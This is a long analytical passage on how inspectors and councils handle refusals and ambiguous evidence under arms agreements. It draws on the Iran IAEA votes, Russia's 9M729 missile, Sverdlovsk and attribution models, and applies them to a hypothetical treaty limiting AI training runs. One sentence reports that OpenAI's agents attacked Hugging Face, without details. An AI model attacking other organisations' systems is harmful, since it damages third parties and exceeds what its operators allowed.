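Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. An operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote did not cause it. But the bombing turned a dispute about old uranium particles into one about the whole stockpile. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran has not accounted for this uranium since.

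On 2 July 2025 Iran signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and that September it agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). It cancelled the Cairo arrangement in November after the agency's Board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

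The Board's votes were as follows:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Finding restated and access demanded | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The 2005 figures come from the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005), and the June 2026 figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board has 35 members and normally decides by a majority of those voting for or against. Under the chemical weapons Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, all of these resolutions would have needed 24 votes and would have failed.

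The Board took 454 days to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council. The four governments that proposed the report say the IAEA's Statute made it mandatory. By their own account, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board postponed it at five successive meetings to give Iran more time. They concluded that more time was unlikely to change anything. The delay was defensible while talks were possible, but Iran lost nothing with each postponement. An AI agreement could require a finding to go to the higher body on a fixed date unless members vote to wait.

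Iran now argues that it cannot comply. Its ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran, Russia and China said in November that full inspections could resume only after hostilities and threats ended and Iran had guarantees against further attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. They cited the inspections Iran had allowed at its Bushehr power station as proof of good faith.

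Iran's defence has some force. Inspectors cannot reasonably enter a collapsed tunnel, and the United States both bombed the sites and sponsored the resolutions about lack of access to them. A state that destroys a site should not be able to use the missing evidence as proof of its accusation. But the defence explains only the lack of access. Iran could still report what material it has and where, and Western governments say it has not done so. The defence also cannot explain the 2025 finding, which the Board made before the bombing.

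The Security Council has not acted, and Russia and China can veto any measure. In October, at one of its meetings, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In his November report, Grossi again wrote that the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. By then inspectors had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half.

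### Russia's 9M729 missile

When the United States began to suspect Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it could no longer send inspectors. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Baker counts the treaty's verification system among the strongest for nuclear arms and credits such systems with detecting every known attempt at a serious violation, including the development of a banned missile. After detecting the violation, Washington had the harder task of persuading other governments without an inspectorate to support its finding.

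American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. That July the State Department's annual compliance report publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but did not name the missile or give evidence. Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. The State Department later wrote that it had privately given Russian officials the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. An American official first publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty.

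Most allies could not check the accusation themselves. In December 2017 NATO expressed only serious concern. At their summit in July 2018, its leaders treated Russia's failure to give a credible answer as evidence of a violation, but said only that a violation was the most plausible assessment. In November the Dutch government told its parliament that it could confirm the violation independently.

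That month Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had hidden the violation. It had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look legal on its own. On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers concluded that Russia had broken the treaty. They reached this conclusion more than four years after the public accusation but within days of the public explanation, although private briefings had probably done much to persuade them.

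In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and container and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and most of its allies did not attend. Even if they had, the display could not have disproved the accusation, because looking at a stationary missile reveals little about how far it can fly.

The disclosures helped NATO to agree on who was to blame when the treaty ended, but Russia kept the 9M729 missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile of its own later that month. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country, and another Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the accusation was right. The Americans presumably held back details in 2014 because these would have shown Russia more about how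 they were watching it. Fuller disclosure then might have won over the allies years sooner, but there is little sign that it would have made Russia give up the missile.

Between two powers, an open refusal can be as hard to punish as a violation that takes secret evidence to prove. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had refused to resume inspections after the pandemic and had not attended the treaty's joint commission, as Wasil and colleagues recount in their case studies of security agreements. Russia suspended its participation the next month.

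### Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk

Two accusations against the Soviet Union show that a refusal can badly mislead investigators, toward a wrong finding of guilt or of innocence. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with poisons made from fungi. Refugees from Laos had described a sticky yellow substance that fell from the sky and made people ill. When Haig made the accusation, the physical evidence was essentially one sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia.

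The accusation weakened as others tested it. British government scientists found no such poisons in their samples. The yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in large swarms. In 1984 the team was caught in a shower of these droppings in Thailand. American government investigators who worked from Bangkok between 1983 and 1985 could not confirm the attacks either. The United States never withdrew the charge, and a few researchers still think that chemical attacks of some kind took place. Soldiers certainly attacked the refugees' villages with ordinary weapons.

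The accused governments refused to let a UN expert group into Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, as guilty governments might, and the group reported in 1982 that it could not reach a conclusion. A closed, hostile government at war may refuse foreign investigators whatever it has done, so its refusal is weak evidence for a particular charge. The Americans also made their accusation before seeking confirmation. Independent laboratories should first have tested the sample alongside leaves from places where nobody had reported an attack, because a government finds it very hard to take back a charge once its secretary of state has made it.

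The Sverdlovsk accusation was correct. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. In March 1980 the United States asked whether the cause was an accident at a military biological laboratory, which would have suggested a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists found this explanation plausible, including Meselson, who was right to doubt the yellow rain accusation.

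The Convention has no inspections, so nobody could force an investigation. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Tissue samples and notes that two local pathologists had hidden from the security services showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Wasil and colleagues note that the wider weapons programme became known through defectors.

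The admission came more than twelve years after the American question, and it took the collapse of the Soviet Union to produce it. A deadline for a finding would not have helped in 1980, because the accuser could not prove its case and a formal dismissal could have protected the violator for good. It makes more sense to set time limits for the accused party's answers and for temporary measures, and to leave the question of guilt open as long as new evidence can appear. The pathologists' samples are also a reason to seal evidence early, even if nobody can interpret it yet.

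### When an AI site refuses inspection

Suppose the operator in the invented case of the 50,000 chips answers the Verifier's first question about the flat power load by refusing access to the site. In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause and partial penalties. They set no deadlines, and the nuclear cases show why an agreement should.

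The available time depends on the number of chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, the site reaches the limit of 10^26 operations after about 58 days. The IAEA's fastest finding came 51 days after the formal demand, and North Korea's samples had looked wrong for half a year before that. A Verifier that needed two weeks to notice the flat load would have 44 days left. With 200,000 chips, the run would cross the limit in about two weeks, leaving the Verifier no time for a graduated response.

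A possible timetable for the smaller site, starting when the Verifier notices the load on day 14, might look like this:

| Step | Days | What the Verifier asks for | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 14–17 | Which customer has the chips, and for what work | Record a breach of the duty to answer and go to the next step at once |
| Focused investigation | 17–24 | Rental records, readings from each server, a re-run of parts of the work | Order the host government to obtain the records |
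| More intrusive verification | 24–31 | Examination of the code and data | Offer another method that protects secrets, with a short deadline |
| Precautionary pause | From 31 | The chips switched off until the question is settled | Treat the host government as obstructing if it does not enforce the order |
| Partial penalties | After the pause order | Nothing further | Penalise the refusals, without claiming to have proved a forbidden run |

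On day 31 the run would be a little over halfway to the limit, so the Verifier could still prevent the main violation. Almost four weeks would remain, which the party could use to appeal or to stall.

A refusal should count more heavily at some steps than at others. An operator's refusal to say what work its chips are doing is fairly suspicious, because an innocent operator would lose almost nothing by answering. For the third step, Baker and colleagues suggest letting more people examine the Prover's declarations, beginning with its own employees and possibly ending with inspectors who read its code, which would expose real secrets. An honest company might refuse there, much as an innocent government might have kept out the UN experts in 1981. The Verifier should therefore offer the least revealing test that would settle the matter, as the IAEA offered to do at the military building. If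 the operator turns that down too, its refusal is much stronger evidence against it.

**Secret evidence**, such as a tip from an intelligence agency, could be enough for the first two steps, in which the Verifier asks a question or points a satellite at the site. For a finding, the agreement could require evidence that the inspectors collected themselves, or a refusal that they witnessed. The accuser should at least have to tell the accused which site and dates it means, or the accused can claim for years not to understand the charge, as Russia did. The council would also need to see enough evidence to test the charge, and an independent laboratory should check any sample, log or fingerprint before anybody makes a public accusation.

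**The duty to answer** should define what counts as an answer. Like Russia's missile display, a tour of the machine room would reveal little, because racks of chips look the same whatever they have been used for. An operator that claims it cannot give access, perhaps after a fire or a cyberattack, should still have to hand over its customer records and let inspectors verify the damage. If another party to the agreement caused the damage, the missing evidence should not be held against the operator.

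The main weakness of the five steps is that most of them need the Prover's help. Baker and colleagues say that the Verifier could make compliance tests more revealing "with the Prover's cooperation", and the Verifier can only demand a pause. Requests for clarification work well for accidents and misunderstandings, and the arms-control literature that Baker and colleagues cite recommends a permanent commission to handle them. The United States and Russia had such a commission for their missile treaty, but it met about the 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute.

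A host government can make up for some of this if it wants to. It can order its electricity company to cut the supply, which is why the agreement should require it to enforce a pause. A government that refuses has itself obstructed the investigation, so nobody would need to decide whether the company under investigation acted on its behalf. If the government is determined to refuse, the Verifier will have a sound finding that only other governments can act on, as the IAEA did with North Korea.

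Wrongly pausing an operator's chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an hour of one chip's time costs two dollars. At that price, switching off 50,000 chips costs $2.4 million a day. The agreement could compensate an operator that answered promptly and proved innocent, but not one that caused the delay by refusing to answer. That would give honest operators a reason to answer on the first day.

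Baker and colleagues intend partial penalties for a party that commits a large violation through many ambiguous small ones. Suppose that each refusal has a 30 per cent chance of hiding a violation. One refusal would hardly justify a penalty for a forbidden run. After five independent refusals, the chance that at least one hid a violation would be 83 per cent. The council should therefore keep count of refusals rather than treat each one as a new case.

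The formal finding could follow the IAEA's wording and state that the operator refused to cooperate and that the Verifier cannot confirm that no forbidden run took place. When the Verifier cannot confirm this, the agreement could presume that any model trained at the site exceeds the limit, and bar its release without approval, until the operator shows otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the logs without declaring it a proven violator.

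A government could announce its withdrawal from the agreement, as North Korea did with the NPT, then refuse all inspections and have the model before the notice period expired. The NPT requires three months' notice, and the hypothetical training run needs only 58 days to cross the limit. A longer notice period would help only if the pause could still be enforced during it. The agreement could also keep its rules in force after withdrawal for any model trained before the exit date, so that the remaining members could lawfully refuse to host it.

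## Parties with unequal openness and power

Even when two governments sign the same AI agreement and admit the same inspectors, one may be much more likely to get away with a violation. Parties can differ in how visible their violations are, how good their intelligence is, how much they would gain by cheating, and whether they can block a finding. These differences affect what a Verifier can fairly conclude from its evidence.

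### Four asymmetries

A party's visibility is the chance that outsiders notice when it breaks a rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, contrast a state where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites inspectors would visit with one where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. A forbidden training run would be harder to hide in the open state. The public learned within days that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because two American companies disclosed it. A similar incident in a closed country might never have become public.

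The better a party's intelligence, the more it can find out about what others are doing without their help. A closed state can have excellent spies, and an open state with a small budget may have almost none. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, most NATO allies could not check the American accusation themselves.

The gain from cheating depends on a party's position. One secret training run might let a country slightly behind the leader catch up. A country with few chips would gain much less, because it could not train a leading model even if it cheated.

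A party can block a finding through a formal veto or informal power over the governments that vote, for instance because it sells them chips.

### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose that two parties each violate the agreement 20 per cent of the time, and that inspectors raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where a party has complied. Inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations in the open party and 30 per cent in the closed one. The results of 1,000 inspections of each would be:

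| | Open party | Closed party |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 200 |
| Violations that inspectors catch | 180 | 60 |
| Violations that inspectors miss | 20 | 140 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Clean inspections | 780 | 900 |
| Chance that a clean inspection hides a violation | 3% | 16% |
| Chance that an alarm is false | 18% | 40% |

The open party would have 220 alarms on its record and the closed party 100. Anyone comparing the totals would think the open party cheated more than twice as often, although both cheated equally.

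The same evidence therefore does not justify the same conclusion about both parties. Suppose a council cuts off chip sales only when it is at least 80 per cent sure of a violation. An identical alarm about each party leaves it 82 per cent sure that the open one committed a violation and 60 per cent sure that the closed one did. The council would punish the open party and spare the closed one for the same conduct, because the closed party is secretive.

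More inspections can narrow the gap. A second independent alarm would make the council 90 per cent sure about the closed party. Eight clean inspections of the closed party would give as much assurance as one clean inspection of the open party. But this only works if the inspections can fail for different reasons. If the closed party keeps inspectors out of one building, all eight inspections will miss whatever is in it.

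The council could instead assume that the closed party cheats more often, since a party that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat. If it violated 40 per cent of the time, only 20 per cent of alarms against it would be false, and inspectors would have missed a violation in a third of its clean inspections. But the closed party will object to being presumed more likely to cheat before inspectors have found anything. The false-alarm rate may also differ between the parties, because inspectors who know little about a site may misread innocent activity more often. If the closed party violated at the original 20 per cent rate and inspectors raised false alarms in 10 per cent of its compliant cases, 57 per cent of alarms against it would be false.

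An inspectorate could state with each result how likely it was to detect a violation if there had been one. A clean result from a site where inspectors saw a third of the chips would then count as weaker evidence of compliance than one from a site where they saw all of them.

### Hiding behind a more suspicious party

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed rate of cheating, but governments decide whether to cheat partly based on their chance of getting caught. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this decision for cyberattacks, with one defender and several potential attackers.

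1. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. It compares its benefit with the added risk of retaliation. If false alarms would bring retaliation 10 per cent of the time anyway and an attack would raise this to 50 per cent, it attacks only if the benefit is worth more than 40 per cent of the damage that retaliation would do.
2. The defender receives evidence, which may implicate the attacker, implicate somebody else or suggest that nothing happened.
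3. The defender combines this evidence with how often it expects each suspect to attack. It retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of doing so exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent, where 1 is the cost of punishing an innocent party. A defender that values retaliation at a quarter of that cost must be more than 75 per cent sure.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it mistook a commissioned security test for a Russian attack. Or it can blame the wrong party. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Defense Department networks. The department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from.

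Baliga and colleagues' main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose a forbidden training run leaves the same trail of resellers and shell companies whether country A or country B ordered it. If both cheat equally often, each is 50 per cent likely to be responsible. If A starts to cheat three times as often as B, the probability that B is responsible drops to 25 per cent. A verifier that questions only suspects above 40 per cent will stop questioning B, so B can cheat more safely. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because this encourages everyone else to attack. An AI agreement that covered only the United States and China could have the same weakness.

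Better evidence can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Deterrence always improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it detects more attacks and identifies the culprits correctly. In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. At first it misses a third of all attacks, but evidence that looks Saudi always comes from a Saudi attack. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough of Saudi-looking evidence to act on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in Israeli-looking evidence also drops, from 76 to 67 per cent, and it stops retaliating altogether. The two countries, which used to attack on 80 and 50 per cent of their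 opportunities, now attack every time.

A similar problem could arise if a Verifier got much better at detecting forbidden runs on rented chips but no better at identifying the tenants.

Very precise evidence can also backfire. In another example, the United States retaliates often enough when moderately good evidence points to North Korea that North Korea attacks at only 25 per cent of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. When the snippet is missing, the United States is less sure who attacked and retaliates less, so attacks rise to 33 per cent of opportunities. A signed workload certificate could have the same effect if governments began to dismiss accusations made without one.

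Unequal openness also affects who gets framed. Baliga and colleagues model an attacker that can imitate others, and find that it prefers to imitate those that attack often or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence against such a party is convincing because its real attacks usually leave that evidence. An open country's violations are easier to detect, so it would be a good target for framing. For example, a closed state that wanted to train a forbidden model might do it on an American cloud, under the name of an American company.

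The defender does better if it commits to a retaliation policy in advance, but that policy should not increase retaliation after every kind of evidence. In one example, a defender without a policy retaliates half the time after either middling or strong evidence. With the best policy, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, had already advised the United States to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it is not. This policy would favour closed parties, because the evidence against them is more often ambiguous.

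The model takes the quality of evidence as given, so states cannot choose to be closed. It also assumes that retaliation is always credible once the defender is sure enough, which leaves out most of what makes a great power hard to punish. Finally, it includes no agreement that the attackers might want to preserve.

### When the victim stays silent

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, deal with power more directly. In their "blame game", one state decides whether to attack another, and the victim decides whether to blame it publicly. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. It may be invulnerable because its attack cannot be traced or because the victim has no suitable response. A knowledgeable victim knows whether the attacker is vulnerable, but other victims have to guess.

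A victim gains *g* if it blames a vulnerable attacker. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses *C*, because it looks weak or provokes retaliation. If it stays silent, it loses *n*, for example through public anger at its inaction. A victim that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces should blame the attacker if the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the threshold is 50 per cent. If public anger raised *n* to 3, the threshold would drop to 17 per cent. A government that faces a free press may therefore make accusations with less confidence that the attacker is vulnerable than a government that can keep an incident out of the news.

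The attacker's decision depends on its gain from attacking and its loss if the victim blames it. Suppose a vulnerable attacker would gain 2 and lose 10, and expects blame only from a knowledgeable victim. It will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the victim is knowledgeable. If it would gain 6 instead, the chance must exceed 60 per cent. So the more a party would gain from a secret training run, the more likely it must think it is that its opponent is knowledgeable before it will hold back.

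An attacker that is invulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. Edwards and colleagues think that a victim facing such an attacker can rationally stay silent. When Israel bombed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not at first acknowledge the attack. Japan did not directly accuse China of halting exports of rare earths to force the release of a fishing captain. Both victims knew who was responsible. An AI agreement whose strongest members were invulnerable to blame could produce few accusations even with an excellent inspectorate.

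Unequal ability to gather intelligence is also dangerous. A government that cannot identify attackers, and doubts that blame would hurt its rival, expects to become a victim and may strike first because it has little to lose. Edwards and colleagues infer that two rivals would be more stable if both could attribute attacks well, although they also find that a victim rarely gains by improving its own attribution alone. Their argument about striking first is informal. In an AI agreement, that argument would be a reason to use electricity and network readings that both sides receive, rather than rely on each side's own satellites and spies.

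A state can also blame a government for what others do on that government's territory. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets that another group fired from there. The model predicts that Hamas would restrain the group if blame would hurt Hamas more than the attacks would help it, and Edwards and colleagues write that Hamas usually did restrain the group. A rule that held governments responsible for AI companies on their territory might work the same way where the government controls the companies. But Baliga and colleagues object to holding governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, because a server's location is weak evidence of who used it. The location of a rented chip is also weak evidence of who used it.

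The blame game has only two players and one round, and it counts future consequences as part of the payoffs. It excludes cases where a victim accuses a party it knows is innocent, which is a serious risk in an agreement that lets a finding justify sanctions. It also treats knowledge as all or nothing and does not distinguish doubt about who broke the rule from doubt about whether an accusation would have any effect, as an AI Verifier would have to.

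### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman explain why a state with nothing to hide would keep inspectors out, which neither model above does. In their model, one state worries that a second will secretly arm, and the second decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm. Monitors detect secret arming more often if the second state is open, but openness can also reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

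One of the two requirements for a deal is transparency, which means that monitors must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive. Suppose that a secret effort costs 2, has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period and would bring a gain of 40. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. If the reward for keeping the deal is worth 10, and the state loses it on discovery, the chance of discovery must be at least 60 per cent. The other side always notices a successful effort, which contributes 20 percentage points, so the monitors must detect at least half of the unsuccessful efforts. If the gain were 50, they would have to detect at least three-quarters.

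The security requirement limits how much the monitors may learn. If they learn too much, the state that sent them would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Suppose an open state can accept inspections that catch up to 90 per cent of secret efforts before reaching this limit, and a closed state only 40 per cent. With the numbers above, the open state can make a deal and the closed state cannot, even if both sincerely want one. The closed state's limit is lower because inspectors learn more new information there, and the sites they visit are more likely to hold military secrets. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

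Iraq in the 1990s shows how this can lead to a false accusation. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons work, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington, since American-led investigators later settled whether Iraq had such weapons. But those investigators worked after the invasion had removed the government that obstructed inspections, so their success is weak evidence of what an earlier deal could have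 achieved.

Open countries have secrets too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had. Governments did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

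Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not that it caused that share of the spending. Their model has no false alarms, so nobody in it punishes an innocent party. The suspect is always a known state, which leaves out private companies. Only one side can arm in the main model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can. The model's payoffs do not change with domestic politics, but Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

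### Better AI monitoring exposes more secrets

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the trade-off to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, published it on the security website War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and a joint secretariat checks them.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms-control agreements. Daley cites its comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. He places AI clusters between the two because they are easy to notice but may do commercial, scientific and military work. Inspectors who checked one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise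 its chips and which sites serve the military.

Daley mainly argues that better analysis makes this worse. An AI system that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it, especially if it combines the data with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A better model could do the same years later with stored data. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Domestic opponents can then cite the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires even more access.

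No measurement can determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. If each inspection had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, three inspections would have had a 66 per cent chance of exposing one, and seven a 92 per cent chance. A government could reasonably defend either number of inspections. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

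The most direct response is to report whether a party complied without revealing its data. Baker and colleagues propose that devices vetted by both sides analyse the records confidentially. A device that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" once a day would release at most 365 bits a year, less than a line of ordinary text. The missile-factory sensor worked on a similar principle. Daley agrees with the aim, which he calls "filterability", and wants the inspected party to be able to check what monitors collected and kept. But he considers it a conjecture that such filters would work against a determined state. The filters also cannot restrict what a rival's intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

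A filter protects secrets only while the result is "compliant", because an alarm leads to a closer look. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate assumed earlier, a compliant party checked monthly would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing false alarms would therefore protect secrets as well as innocent parties. The agreement could also require a second, independent check before inspectors ask for anything more revealing.

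Better analysis could also reduce the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles became possible, after similar talks had failed in 1964, because satellites let each side check the other from outside. AI might allow similar checks on data centres by finding them in satellite images and electricity records. A closed state would then have less to lose by admitting inspectors, since its rivals would already know much of what the inspectors would see. But this would help mostly with finding a data centre, and less with identifying the tenant who uses it.

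Daley wants both sides to test monitoring tools together before negotiations harden, and measure what each tool detects and what information it leaks. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing ideas for verifying a nuclear test ban, and concedes that work on AI cannot take that long. He also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A government that believed a short lead would give it lasting dominance would have no reason to join, however well the filters worked.

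Limiting what investigators learn is harder in attribution than in detection. A device can report whether a run exceeded the limit without revealing anything else, but to learn who ordered the run, investigators need contracts, payments and messages. A closed government would be especially reluctant to hand these over, since they may show how it directs its companies. One compromise is to encrypt the sealed customer records that providers deposit, so that nobody can open them without keys from both the host government and the inspectorate. The agreement would then have to say what happens if monitoring detects a possible violation and the government withholds its key.

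## What equal treatment means in an embargo

Governments that cannot agree on who broke a rule can still restrict everyone. In a war they usually do this with an impartial embargo, also called a blanket embargo, which bans the supply of weapons to every side. A partial embargo bans supplies to one side or to named groups, so whoever imposes it has to choose a target. Hogendoorn's *The Humanitarian Impact of UN Arms Embargoes* counts 20 mandatory arms embargoes that the UN Security Council declared between 1990 and 2008. The Council intended eleven to end or limit fighting, and nine of those applied to all parties.

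### Three meanings of neutrality

Diplomats tend to call an impartial embargo neutral. They may mean that the same rule applies to everybody, that the rule affects everybody equally, or that the body imposing it does not say who is to blame. An embargo can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others.

Suppose the Council bans the sale of tanks to two armies, one of which has its own tank factory. The same rule binds both, but only the army without a factory runs short. To affect them equally, the Council would need different rules for each, such as letting that army import a few tanks.

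The choice of whom to embargo is also separate from blame. In 1992 the Security Council held Serbia and Montenegro largely responsible for the war in Bosnia and imposed economic sanctions on them alone. Yet it kept its arms embargo on every republic of the former Yugoslavia, including Bosnia, as Szasz (1995) describes in *Peacekeeping in Operation*. The Council could also restrict only one side's weapons without blaming it, for instance because that side was about to win.

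The rules "nobody may buy weapons" and "anybody who breaks the ceasefire may not buy weapons" both treat the parties alike, but the second leads to a partial embargo as soon as one party breaks the ceasefire, and it requires attribution. In 2000, a UN panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi preferred the kind of impartiality in the second rule. In the passage that the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces, the panel wrote that impartiality means adhering to the principles of the UN Charter and is not the same as treating all parties equally at all times. *Lessons Not Learned* (Berdal 2000) cites a similar definition by the political scientist John Ruggie, for whom impartial force means responding to violations without prior bias. By these definitions, a partial embargo can be impartial if the Council would have imposed it on the other side for the same conduct.

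### How an embargo changes the balance of forces

Hogendoorn, who had served on a UN panel of arms experts, studied embargoes for his doctorate. He thinks governments rely on a simple theory in which an embargo means fewer weapons, fewer weapons mean less fighting, and less fighting leads to peace. His own account starts from the relative strength of the two sides, because he believes they negotiate when the military balance shifts.

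Hogendoorn distinguishes four cases, depending on whether the embargo is impartial or partial and whether the forces are equal or unequal when it begins. The table below illustrates them with invented numbers. Each side loses 20 heavy guns a month and, unless embargoed, buys 20 replacements. The last case takes up two rows because its result depends on which side the embargo covers.

| Embargo | Forces at the start | Result Hogendoorn expects | Guns at the start | Guns after three months |
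|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Equal | Still equal, so a stalemate | 100 and 100 | 40 and 40 |
| Impartial | Unequal | The better-armed side keeps its advantage | 300 and 100 | 240 and 40 |
| Partial | Equal | The side that can still buy gains the advantage | 100 and 100 | 40 and 100 |
| Partial, on the stronger side | Unequal | The weaker side gains ground | 300 and 100 | 240 and 100 |
| Partial, on the weaker side | Unequal | The stronger side pulls further ahead | 300 and 100 | 300 and 40 |

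When equal forces come under an impartial embargo, both shrink and neither gains an advantage. Hogendoorn expects this to prolong the war. Some scholars of negotiation, notably William Zartman, think a stalemate can bring the parties to talks if it hurts both badly enough, so it is unclear how the war would end in this case.

When forces are unequal, an impartial embargo can increase the stronger side's relative advantage. In the example, both sides lose 60 guns, but the stronger side goes from having three times as many guns as its opponent to having six times as many. "Equal effects" is therefore ambiguous too, since an embargo can reduce each side's weapons by the same number and still change the balance between them.

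A partial embargo on one of two equal forces gives the other side the advantage, whether or not that side deserves it. If the forces in the example are unequal, an embargo on the stronger side makes the two equal after ten months, while an embargo on the weaker side leaves it with no guns after five months. A council that chooses the wrong target could cause the aggressor to win the war.

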